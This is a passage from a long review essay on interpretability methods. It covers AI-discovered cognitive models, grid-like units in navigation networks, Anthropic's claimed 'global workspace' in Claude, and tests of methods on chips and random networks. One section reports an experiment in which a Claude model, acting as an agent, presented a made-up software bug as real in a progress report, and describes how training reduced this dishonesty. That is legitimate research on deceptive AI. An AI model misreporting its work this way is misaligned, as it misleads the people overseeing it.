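Researchers can avoid interpreting weights if the model is a short program from the start. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly edit programs that predict a subject's next choice, and kept the ones that predicted well. For each of three species, the search found programs that predicted choices better than the best models written by hand.

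In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) improved the search and applied it to five datasets from people, monkeys, rats and flies. Their best programs predicted about as well as recurrent networks but were long and repetitive. By a standard measure of the effort needed to understand a program, they were nearly 13 times as complex as the handwritten models. A further stage of the search looked for simpler programs that were only slightly less accurate. By the same measure, the simplest took about 60 per cent as much effort to understand as the handwritten models, and almost all the programs still predicted better than those models. The best predictors were again the hardest to read, so code is not automatically easier to understand than a network.

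Even the readable programs could be misread. In a task where people chose between four options, the programs seemed to adjust the value of the chosen option gradually, as in reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed parts of the code to see what mattered, they found that the program could simply replace the old value with the latest reward. The programs use names such as "learning rate" that the language model took from the existing literature, so this method isn't free of inherited concepts either.

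In the corrected account, the values of the unchosen options drift towards a recent average of rewards. Suppose someone picks the same option twice. The second reward replaces the first as that option's value, so the first now counts only towards the average, and if it was high, it raises the values of the other options. A high reward on the last trial should therefore encourage people to repeat their choice, while high rewards on earlier trials should encourage them to switch. Standard reinforcement learning does not predict this pattern, but Kasenberg and colleagues found it when they went back to the data.

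Ji-An and colleagues found a different result in networks fitted to choices in a similar four-option task. Rewards sometimes *lowered* the values of the unchosen options. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because only differences between values affect a choice. Raising the chosen option's value by 10 and the other values by 2 has the same immediate effect as raising the chosen option's value by 7 and lowering the others by 1. The two accounts could still predict different choices on later trials, so researchers could fit both to the same people's choices and compare their predictions about when a reward from several trials ago makes someone switch.

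## Grid-like units in networks trained to navigate

Ji-An and colleagues trained networks to imitate animals' choices. Neuroscientists also train networks, without animal data, on a problem that an animal's brain has to solve, and then check whether the units come to resemble brain cells. Some researchers concluded from such a resemblance that grid cells look the way they do because that solves the problem of navigation, but others have disputed this.

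A grid cell is a neuron that fires whenever a moving animal reaches one of many places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Each point of the lattice has six equally distant neighbours, so researchers usually call the pattern hexagonal. Grid cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus, where place cells each fire at one or a few spots. Grid cells form modules in which all the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted by different amounts. A rodent has only a handful of modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one to the next.

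Path integration means keeping track of your position by adding up your own movements, as when you cross a dark room. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain why a grid module suits this task. If each spot had its own place cell, the current cell and the animal's step would determine which cell fires next, but the brain would need a cell for every spot. Combinations of cells that each fire at several scattered places can cover more ground, but the brain would have to learn separately how a step changes each combination. In a grid module, a step north from any of a cell's firing places always activates the same next cell. A few modules with different spacings can together distinguish a great many positions.

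Experiments also connect grid cells with path integration. Removing a type of receptor from the region around the entorhinal cortex disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the animals became worse at path integration. Researchers disagree about whether the need to path-integrate explains why grid cells fire in a lattice pattern.

### Three networks with grids

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained recurrent networks to output the coordinates of a simulated animal in a two-dimensional arena, given its velocity. Some units developed grid-like patterns, though many of the grids were square rather than hexagonal, as in animals. Other units were active along the walls or in parallel bands, as some entorhinal cells are. Cueva and Wei suggested that such cells may be a natural way for a recurrent circuit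 to represent space efficiently.

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues trained a larger network to report its position through simulated place cells. Each place cell's target activity was a Gaussian, a smooth bump centred on one spot. Some units in the layer before the output had activity patterns that looked hexagonal. DeepMind, the AI company that announced the work, wrote that these units had "spontaneously emerged within the network".

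To decide whether a unit is grid-like, researchers divide the arena into small squares and map the unit's average activity in each. They then calculate a grid score, which is high if the map looks much the same after a 60-degree turn (six-fold symmetry). A high score doesn't guarantee a lattice, because a triangular pattern that never repeats can also score well. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) found that the units of Banino and colleagues scored no higher than smoothed random noise.

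Sorscher and colleagues obtained much more regular lattices from a simpler recurrent network by keeping the hidden units' activations non-negative and giving each simulated place cell a centre-surround target (a bump with a ring of inhibition around it). When they also encouraged small weights, the network could track its position well outside the arena where it had trained.

Sorscher and colleagues then found that the network's stable patterns of activity formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, as in recordings from real grid cells. When they arranged the units on a sheet according to their lattices, the units on average excited their neighbours and inhibited those further away, as in models that theorists had designed by hand. They concluded that path integration and hexagonal grids are linked.

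### More than 11,000 networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, asked how likely a network trained to path-integrate is to develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, varying the network type, activation function, training procedure and target. A network passed the task if its error was below 10 centimetres, and counted as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit had a grid score above 0.8.

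Most of the networks learned to path-integrate, but few had even one grid-like unit. Schaeffer and colleagues plot both shares but don't give percentages in the main text. They write that such networks "almost always" learn the task and "almost never" learn grids. The exact shares would mean little, because they depend on how many networks the researchers trained with each setting. The researchers concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grids, which should have made grids more common.

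The choice of target mattered most. Networks trained to output ordinary coordinates, polar coordinates or Gaussian bumps learned to path-integrate without developing grids. Grids appeared with a target called a difference of softmaxes, which subtracts a wide bump from a narrow one to produce the inhibitory surround. The earlier papers had described a slightly different target, a difference of Gaussians with two bumps of equal height, but their code used the difference of softmaxes. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target the papers described, they found no grids.

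Even the successful networks lacked some features of the brain's grid system. Each developed only one grid module, and the width of the target bump determined its spacing. Real place cells have no inhibitory surround, their firing fields vary in width, and they often fire in several places. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the targets varied widths and several bumps each, the networks estimated position just as accurately, but the grids disappeared.

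### How the target produces the lattice

Sorscher and colleagues had explained why the target matters so much. The network's output layer only multiplies the hidden units' activations by weights and adds them up. The hidden units' maps must therefore be patterns that add up to the place cells' target maps. For a single hidden unit, the problem is to

minimise ‖P − ggᵀP‖² + σ(g), with gᵀg = 1

where each column of P is one place cell's target map and g is the hidden unit's map. The first term measures how badly g reproduces the targets, and σ(g) is a penalty for negative activations.

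The best g for the first term depends on how similar the target activity is at different locations. If the place cells cover the arena evenly and their firing fields all have the same shape, this similarity depends only on the distance and direction between the locations. The candidate maps are then approximately waves, which look like parallel stripes of high and low activity. The best wave is the one that is strongest in the target activity.

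The table below compares three targets. I calculated the strengths for a wide bump twice as wide as the narrow one, in an unlimited arena. Wavelengths are in multiples of the narrow bump's width (its standard deviation).

| Wavelength | Single bump | Narrow minus wide, equal totals | Narrow minus wide, equal heights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wave (uniform activity) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 |
| 12.6 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 2.38 |
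| 6.3 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| 4.2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 3.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A single bump's strongest component is uniform activity, so it doesn't favour a repeating pattern. Subtracting a wider bump with the same total removes the uniform component and most of the long waves, leaving a peak at a wavelength of about 6.3 widths. Softmaxes have equal totals because a softmax rescales numbers to add up to 1. If the bumps have equal heights instead, the wide bump's total is four times the narrow one's, and uniform activity is again the strongest component.

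The bumps are round, so the strongest wave can run in any direction. Any mixture of waves with this wavelength reproduces the targets equally well, so the choice between mixtures depends on the penalty for negative activations. Two waves at right angles add up to a square pattern that ranges from 2 to −2, while three waves at 60 degrees to one another can add up to a pattern that ranges from 3 to only −1.5. The three-wave pattern incurs a smaller penalty because its troughs are shallower relative to its peaks, which form a triangular lattice. The lattice spacing is about 1.15 times the wavelength, so the width of the target bump, which sets the wavelength, also sets the spacing of the grid.

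This derivation does not involve movement, so it applies to any network that has to produce these targets through one layer of weights, whether or not it path-integrates.

### The reply from Sorscher and colleagues

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that the critics' results agree with their own theory. They wrote that grids "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should", and do not emerge when it predicts they should not.

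The theory from Sorscher and colleagues sets three conditions for hexagonal grids. The targets must have a centre-surround shape, so that the strongest wave has a definite wavelength. They must be narrow compared with the arena, so that waves in many directions fit inside it. The hidden units' activations must not be negative. If one condition fails, the theory predicts a different pattern. Wide targets should give square grids, as in Cueva and Wei's networks, because only waves parallel to the walls fit the arena well. Narrow centre-surround targets should give irregular patterns if activations can be negative. Sorscher and colleagues tested three kinds of network, and each produced square, irregular and hexagonal patterns under the expected conditions.

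On this view, the conditions come from a mathematical argument, not from adjusting settings until grids happen to appear. The argument also implies what should happen without those conditions, so the many networks without grids support the theory. Sorscher and colleagues understood the critics to be accusing them of "non-transparent fine-tuning". They also reported that grids still appeared when they changed the width of the target bump, and released code in which Gaussian targets produced lattices.

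I think this answers the fine-tuning objection well, because a theory that predicts square, irregular and hexagonal patterns from different conditions explains much more than the result of one lucky setting. But the theory is mainly about what the training target contains, while the original claim was about path integration.

In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) object that the centre-surround target doesn't improve path integration, so the task gives no reason to choose it. They say their criticism was never about fine-tuning. Sorscher and colleagues had themselves shown that a shallow network with no velocity signal can develop grids when trained on the same targets.

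Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the theory's accuracy. The theory allows a range of relative heights for the two bumps, but in 1,086 training runs across that range, only one network did better than those trained on softmaxes. Two more networks with the same settings but different random starting weights did poorly. Sorscher and colleagues had tested bump widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 8 to 20 centimetres and found that small changes in width could make the grids disappear. The new code for Gaussian targets switched off half the units in one layer at random during training. When the units were left on, the lattices vanished but the network still path-integrated well.

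Recordings give little evidence that the brain uses centre-surround targets. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) used data from biological place cells to test whether individual cells have an inhibitory surround and whether the population represents all locations in the same way, and found evidence against both. Dorrell and Whittington consider the need for particular settings "clearly not fatal", since a brain could have them, but they consider the unrealistic place cells a more serious problem.

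### What the grid units do in the network

Path integration does seem to explain why the grids in a real module share a single orientation. Dorrell and Whittington point out that when a network only has to encode position, centre-surround targets produce two groups of lattices, rotated 30 degrees from each other. When the network also has to path-integrate, its lattices line up. For an animal's step to have the same effect on every cell's pattern, the lattices need to be shifted copies of one another.

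But the grid units may not do the path integration. Schøyen and colleagues found that these networks could still path-integrate without their grid units, as did Pettersen and colleagues. Units with striped patterns seem to do it instead. Chu and colleagues explained that the network splits movement across the floor into two separate directions. Striped units track each direction, and the network builds its grid units from them because the training target rewards hexagonal patterns.

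The brain appears to use a different mechanism. Some entorhinal cells respond to both position on the lattice and direction of movement. In the leading hand-designed models, these cells receive input from ordinary grid cells and send activity to grid cells whose lattices are shifted in that direction. Estimates of the connections between real cells match this arrangement. Dorrell and Whittington know of no trained network that path-integrates this way.

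A good fit to brain recordings had not revealed the difference. In 2021, Nayebi and colleagues reported that networks trained on these targets predicted one mouse's entorhinal activity almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that some networks predict better because their activity varies in more independent ways, which makes it easier to fit to the recordings. They found that these two properties were correlated across types of network, and other researchers found similar correlations for vision in macaques and hearing in people. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that the correlation isn't strong evidence yet. Guest and Martin describe the same gap between matching data and sharing a mechanism in models of behaviour.

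### Grids without place-cell targets

Since 2022, researchers have obtained grids without specifying what the network's place cells should look like. Dorrell and Whittington describe a network by Schaeffer and colleagues that was trained to encode position. Training rewarded it for updating its activity correctly after each movement, keeping different places distinguishable, making differences in activity between nearby places proportional to the distance between them, and using little activity. Its activations also could not be negative. The network developed several modules, and the lattices within each module were aligned.

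Dorrell and Whittington trace the multiple modules to the way training rewards the network for telling places apart. With a linear measure of similarity, the network keeps gaining by separating places that it already distinguishes well, and the best codes are place cells or a single grid module. Dorrell and colleagues instead proposed a penalty that, for each pair of places x and x′, is proportional to

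exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² / 2σ²)

where g(x) is now the activity of all the units at x, and σ sets how far apart two patterns of activity must be to count as distinct. Moving two identical patterns apart by σ lowers this expression from 1 to 0.61. Moving them from 3σ to 4σ apart lowers it by only about 0.01. The network therefore gains most by separating places that it still confuses, and a combination of modules does this well.

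These objectives also involve choices. The requirement about distances needs a scale for which places count as nearby, and in one of the models Dorrell and Whittington review, this scale sets the lattice spacing. The networks also have separate weights for each movement, so they can't develop the cells that fire in a lattice and also respond to direction. But an animal has reasons to distinguish places and save energy whether or not its cells form a lattice, whereas simulated place cells were given an inhibitory surround mainly because it produces grids.

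More recent work studies networks trained to predict their next inputs. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) argues mathematically that such a network will learn path integration, and derives the hexagonal pattern from the requirement that all directions be treated alike. Its framework still includes place cells with Gaussian receptive fields. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) trained one recurrent network to predict its next sensory observation from distorted earlier observations and signals about its own movement. Each unit could excite or inhibit other units, but not both, as is true of most neurons. Both grid and place cells appeared in the hidden layers, so in this model place cells result from training rather than being its target. Repeating the training with many other settings, as Schaeffer and colleagues did in 2022, would show how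 much the result depends on the constraint on the units.

### Assumptions in the training

An eLife reviewer of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* distinguishes two uses for such models. If a network with realistic constraints develops grids when trained on a task, this supports the idea that grid cells serve that task. If researchers already know that grid cells serve the task, they can use a model to find which biological constraints produce the grids. The reviewer notes that critics have faulted Sorscher and colleagues, among others, for trying to do both at once. When neither the task nor the constraints are settled, researchers can adjust the constraints until grids appear and then attribute the grids to the task.

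Interpreting the finished network can't correct this mistake. In the Othello case, the misleading assumption was in a probe's labels, and researchers could expose it by trying other labels on the same network. But the lattice in a grid network is real, so an accurate account of the units, their connections and their effects would include it. Such an account could show that striped units do the path integration, but not whether the network would have developed a lattice if trained on a different target.

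To find out which training choices produce the grids, researchers have to train new networks on the same task and change one choice at a time. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed the target, meaning the output the networks were trained to produce, the networks still learned to path-integrate but usually had no grids. The original claim should therefore be narrowed to say that networks with non-negative activations can develop hexagonal grids when they learn to path-integrate by reproducing narrow centre-surround place cells. Whether the brain's grid cells arise for a similar reason depends on whether anything in the brain serves as that target.

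## A claimed global workspace in a language model

Researchers who trained networks to navigate could compare the networks' units with recordings of grid cells. When researchers at Anthropic looked for a "global workspace" inside the company's Claude models, they used a psychological theory for comparison instead.

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. According to this theory, the brain contains many specialised processes, such as vision, language and movement, which run fast, in parallel and largely in isolation. They share one limited channel, the workspace. Whatever enters it becomes available to all of them, so a driver who notices a red light can brake, mention it to a passenger or change the route.

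Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the neural version of global workspace theory they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux, in which neurons with long connections amplify selected information and spread it across the cortex. This version predicts "ignition", meaning that about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus, activity either spreads suddenly and sustains itself or dies away, with little in between. It also predicts a bottleneck, which would explain why people concentrating on one thing can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit.

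### Looking for words the model could say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. They did so because people can report what is in their workspace. They worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

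At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a vector that every layer reads and adds to. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a tiny change to this vector at layer ℓ and position t would change the final layer's vector at that position and all later ones. They averaged the result over positions and over 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into word scores gives one direction for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. J_ℓ is averaged over many texts because an activation can have an unusual effect in any one of them. In a question about legs, adding to the "spider" direction might mainly raise the score of "8", but over many texts it should mostly raise the score of "spider".

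There are more of these directions than the vector has dimensions, so a mixture of enough of them could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few in each mixture, usually no more than 25, and none in negative amounts. The J-space is the set of activations that such mixtures can produce. The J-space part of a real activation accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance.

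The paper's main intervention swaps the amounts of two words in an activation. If the activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap leaves 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything else stays the same.

### Reporting a thought and holding one in mind

The researchers asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer", but after they replaced its internal direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", it answered "Rugby". This test could hardly have failed, since they had chosen the directions for their effect on which words the model outputs.

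Comparing the J-space with the rest of the activation is more informative. The researchers split the model's representation of each concept into a J-space part, which accounts for 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. When they made changes of equal size, swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. The remainder's effect disappeared when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. So a small part of the representation controls what the model reports, although a method that selects for effects on words would tend to find such a part.

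People can also keep something in mind while doing something else. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" ranked first on the lens's list in several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. Without any such instruction, the target words almost never appeared.

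However, according to an appendix, just mentioning a concept put it in the J-space nearly as often as telling the model to focus on it. Most of the effect may therefore be priming, which needs no deliberate control. The better evidence for control is that calling the concept irrelevant put it there much less often than just mentioning it did. Telling the model not to think about it hardly helped keep it out.

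### Intermediate steps

The model's response to one prompt counts against the simplest rival description of the J-space, that it stores words about to be said. When the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the output. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the answer that matched the new word in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet and Opus and 54 per cent on Haiku.

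Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answers directly, so the model seems to use the animal before it has the answer. If the "ant" direction simply contained some "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Global workspace theory requires that many different processes be able to use the same content. The researchers tested this by replacing "France" with "China" in Sonnet's internal representations while it answered questions about the capital, the language and the continent. Sonnet gave the answer for China each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with numbers.

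Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the failed swaps of small numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them. Defenders of the theory could use the second explanation to dismiss almost any failed swap, unless researchers can check the directions another way. Gurnee and colleagues also found that swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present before the swap, which fits either explanation.

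A somewhat richer rival explanation is that the model stores intermediate results in a form close to words, and later layers use them. That would explain the spider and country examples without a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had already decoded such intermediate results with a simpler lens and changed the model's answers by patching them.

### Tasks that bypass the J-space

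Workspace theory adds that practised, automatic processing doesn't need the workspace, even when it uses the same information. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues used a task that language models perform routinely, ending a line of text at the right width. That requires some record of how many characters the line already has. They gave Sonnet passages with three different instructions, and swapped every count in the forties for one in the sixties. One passage gave these results:

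| Task | Numbers in the lens | Response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Breaks the line at about the right width | The same |
| Give the character count | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

Across 11 passages, the answers to both questions reliably followed the swap, while the line breaks did not. The unchanged line breaks are weak evidence by themselves, because there were no numbers in the lens to swap. But the model had to be tracking the width somehow, and the count appeared in word form only when a question required it. The first-letter question also rules out a store of words the model is about to say, since that store would contain "F" and not "forty-six".

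A similar experiment used Spanish passages. "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. When the researchers swapped it for "French", Sonnet identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. This suggests that flexible and automatic use are separate, but the evidence is limited because the researchers made the swap only at the words of the question. The model could still imitate the Spanish text, which may never require the name of the language.

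The broadest test removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position over a range of layers, but spared words the model was about to output. The heaviest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. Performance barely dropped on judging sentiment, judging grammar, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. On translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and open trivia questions, it fell well below that of the smaller Haiku model. Performance on maths problems held up much better when the model could write out its working, as expected if written text can replace an internal store.

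This experiment could have failed, because removing the directions might have damaged performance on every task or on none. It's less clear that the damaged tasks are the ones the theory predicts. Most of them require the model to produce its own words, while most of the tasks that survived involve choosing an option or copying from a passage. Someone who thought of the J-space as a supply of content words might have predicted much the same division.

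Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition. They admit that they can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space, and the theory most needs such predictions here.

### Capacity, broadcast and ignition

The J-space has readable content only between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the model's layers. The researchers say the last few layers choose the next word, but concede that they drew this boundary partly after the fact.

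About 25 directions are active at a time, but several often belong to the same idea. When Sonnet read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words so far were present at any point, and one or two in any single layer. When the list contained only animals, nearly all 80 were present after Sonnet had read the first few, including ones that had not yet come up. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words. Human working memory is usually estimated at three or four items, so the capacity may be similar, but the units are hardly the same.

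To test for broadcast, the researchers measured how strongly each layer's hidden units respond to a direction in the layer before. The response to J-space directions was up to about ten times as strong as the response to random ones. The lens selects directions that have large effects on later layers, which explains part of this difference. An untrained network would be a useful further baseline.

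The evidence from attention heads is stronger. Gurnee and colleagues silenced the 1 per cent of heads that best pass J-space content from one position to another. Sonnet could name a concept inserted into its activations in 54 per cent of trials before the heads were silenced and in 9 per cent afterwards. Silencing random heads from the same layers did not lower the rate. Silencing the selected heads changed Sonnet's next-word predictions at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads.

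Dehaene and Naccache objected that an early draft didn't show ignition. They proposed giving a model ambiguous input and checking whether the J-space settles on one interpretation. Gurnee and colleagues later reported a test of this kind. They blended the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activations varied smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38, they were close to those for one country or the other, even when the two were blended equally.

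I find this one of the more impressive results, because it came after an outside prediction and the main measurement didn't use the lens. But activations outside the J-space made the same jump slightly later and less sharply, and other researchers had also found such sharp boundaries in the middle layers of language models. So the jump may be a general property of these networks rather than a sign of entry into a workspace.

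### Training what the model would say

The researchers also predicted that if a model reasons with things it could say, changing what it would say if asked should change how it behaves even when it isn't asked. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to reply with ethical considerations. They then tested it without interruptions.

One test put the model in the position of an agent that had made up a software bug and had to report on its progress. Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the made-up bug as real. Removing 176 directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but did not change the untrained model's score. In a second test, on deceptive role-play, the same kind of removal reversed only part of the improvement.

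No one would expect this from a store of words the model is about to say, though they might if the model were using word-like intermediate results, which is the richer alternative. It would also help to know whether the same reflections improve behaviour when the model learns them in unrelated contexts, since training on ethical text may make a model more honest in general.

### Whether it deserves the name

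Good evidence supports the claim that Sonnet contains word-like representations that control its reports and carry many of its intermediate steps. Researchers outside Anthropic have begun to check this. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited, includes one by Neel Nanda with an independent replication of some findings on an open-weights model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model.

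Whether this is a *global workspace* depends on which parts of the theory are essential. Dehaene and Naccache require global availability and self-monitoring. They think the J-space meets the first requirement and shows preliminary signs of the second. Possible evidence of self-monitoring comes from trials in which Sonnet was told not to think about something. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in its J-space in 93 per cent of these trials, compared with 17 per cent before it was trained as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues call their reading speculative, because the words may be a response to the instruction rather than to a failure to follow it.

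Baars, however, introduced the workspace to explain how isolated processes share results. Gurnee and colleagues don't show that Sonnet has such processes, and every layer in a transformer can read the whole vector anyway, including the 90 per cent or more outside the J-space. Attention also lets the model look up activations from earlier in the text, so information lost from the J-space may still be available. The brain's workspace sustains its contents through loops, which a transformer doesn't have within a single pass through its layers.

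For these reasons, "workspace-like", a term the researchers also use, seems a fairer description than "global workspace". The global workspace name was useful because it led them to compare automatic with flexible tasks and to look for ignition. But it also suggests isolation, competition and consciousness, which nobody has shown in the model to the same standard.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* criticizes the foundation of the method, calling the J-space "an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness". It also objects that researchers give such results human-sounding interpretations before running the proper controls. "Unfalsifiable" is too strong a criticism of the functional claims, because several of the experiments could have contradicted them. It is a better criticism of any inference from those claims to experience,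 which none of the experiments tests.

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and Hugging Face concludes that the results don't settle the question. Dehaene and Naccache hold that information entering the workspace is the same thing as someone becoming conscious of it, but they urge caution, partly because Claude lacks a body and a lasting memory of events.

### What it could tell us about people

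Gurnee and colleagues suggest that learning systems converge on this kind of organisation under the right pressures, so it is not an accident of biology. Their evidence for this is weak because it comes from one family of models trained on human writing. The training text is full of people's reports of their thoughts, and a model may store results as words because it can only output words. They propose a test of this last point. If the form of the output shapes the workspace, models that generate images should develop a visual part.

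Claude gives neuroscientists a specific alternative to look for in the brain, though it can't show that human brains have a workspace. The original neural theory predicted dedicated workspace neurons. In Claude, the same units carry J-space content and everything else, in overlapping directions. Dehaene and Naccache ask whether the prefrontal cortex does something similar. They say some recent recordings suggest it might, but they still think dedicated cells are more likely. Recordings from large numbers of neurons could show which is right.

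## What the methods find in random and redundant networks

Anthropic's researchers trained Claude but didn't design its internal workings, so they have no original design to check their explanation of how it works against. But researchers can test their methods on a system that engineers designed or on an untrained network. A good method should recover the engineers' design and find little in the untrained network.

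### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Engineers know what each of its about 3,500 transistors does. They used three video games as the chip's behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports removing one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checking which games still started. Removing certain transistors stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, so someone who knew nothing about chips might have concluded that those transistors were specific to that game. But transistors make up general-purpose parts such as adders, and a game depends on a particular transistor only because its program uses that part.

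Other methods also found real patterns. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as a visual neuron's activity varies with what an animal sees. When the researchers reduced the whole chip's activity to a few components, some of these matched the clock signal and the signal for reading or writing memory. But none of the methods showed how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and passes numbers through an adder.

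The comparison is a little unfair, because the games are programs stored in memory, not part of the chip. But a language model is also general-purpose and uses the same weights for every prompt. If removing an attention head harms performance on only one of the tasks researchers tried, the head may still do something much more general that the other tasks didn't require.

### Planted algorithms

A transformer is a closer test case than a chip, and researchers can build one that contains an algorithm they have chosen. Tracr, which DeepMind researchers released in 2023, translates a short program into a transformer's weights. Conmy and colleagues reported that year that their automated search for circuits fully recovered the circuit of one such toy model. Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so InterpBench, a 2024 collection of test networks, uses trained networks instead. Their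 training rewards them when patches have the effects expected from the program and when parts outside the intended circuit have no effect. Researchers can then count the connections that a method misses or wrongly includes.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained two networks to solve the same task with different algorithms. Each network receives three pairs of vectors, and a, b and c stand for whether the vectors in each pair are equal. The right answer is "(a and b) or (b and c)", which is logically the same as "b and (a or c)". They trained one network to store "a and b" and "b and c" as intermediate results, and the other to store "b" and "a or c".

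They then analysed both networks with distributed alignment search, the method used to find a shared direction for questions and clefts. Here they used it to search for a rotation of the activations that would make patches have the effects an algorithm predicts. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

| Planted algorithm | Patches it predicted correctly | Patches its rival predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
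| (a and b) or (b and c) | about 100% | about 75% |
| b and (a or c) | about 100% | about 65% |

The method identified the right algorithm both times. But a researcher who had considered only the wrong algorithm might have taken 75 per cent as a sign that it was approximately right. The test also favoured the method, because training had put each planted quantity in its own group of units, where a rotation can easily find it.

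### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in the salmon that seemed to respond. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tests each one. If 10,000 independent tests each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 500 will look significant even if there is no real response. Researchers can avoid this by correcting for the number of tests.

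In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has the same problem. They gave the language model BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations for each sentence. Several of the main directions in which the activations varied were correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance.

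The correlations may be flukes, but the probe succeeds because "wonderful" and "dreadful" produce different activations even with random weights, so it can learn which words go with praise. The information is in the activations, but the network hasn't learned anything about praise. Testing a probe on a random network shows how much it can get from the text before the network has learned anything, whereas a control task measures what a probe can learn by memorising meaningless labels.

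In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights and found that maps of the image regions behind its decisions could still look plausible. Searches for circuits and causal abstractions can also succeed on random networks. Méloux and colleagues list similar results for most of the field's methods.

Méloux and colleagues therefore propose a statistical test that applies the same method to the trained network and to copies of the same design with random weights, and counts a finding only if the trained network stands out. Suppose a probe scores 82 per cent on a trained network and less than that on each of 99 random copies. If training made no difference, the trained network would score highest of the hundred only 1 per cent of the time. When they tried the test on probes, it removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

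They call this "a very low bar". A network that passes has gained something from training, but the researcher may still be wrong about what it gained. In the planted networks, for example, the wrong algorithm did better than guessing.

### Sparse autoencoders

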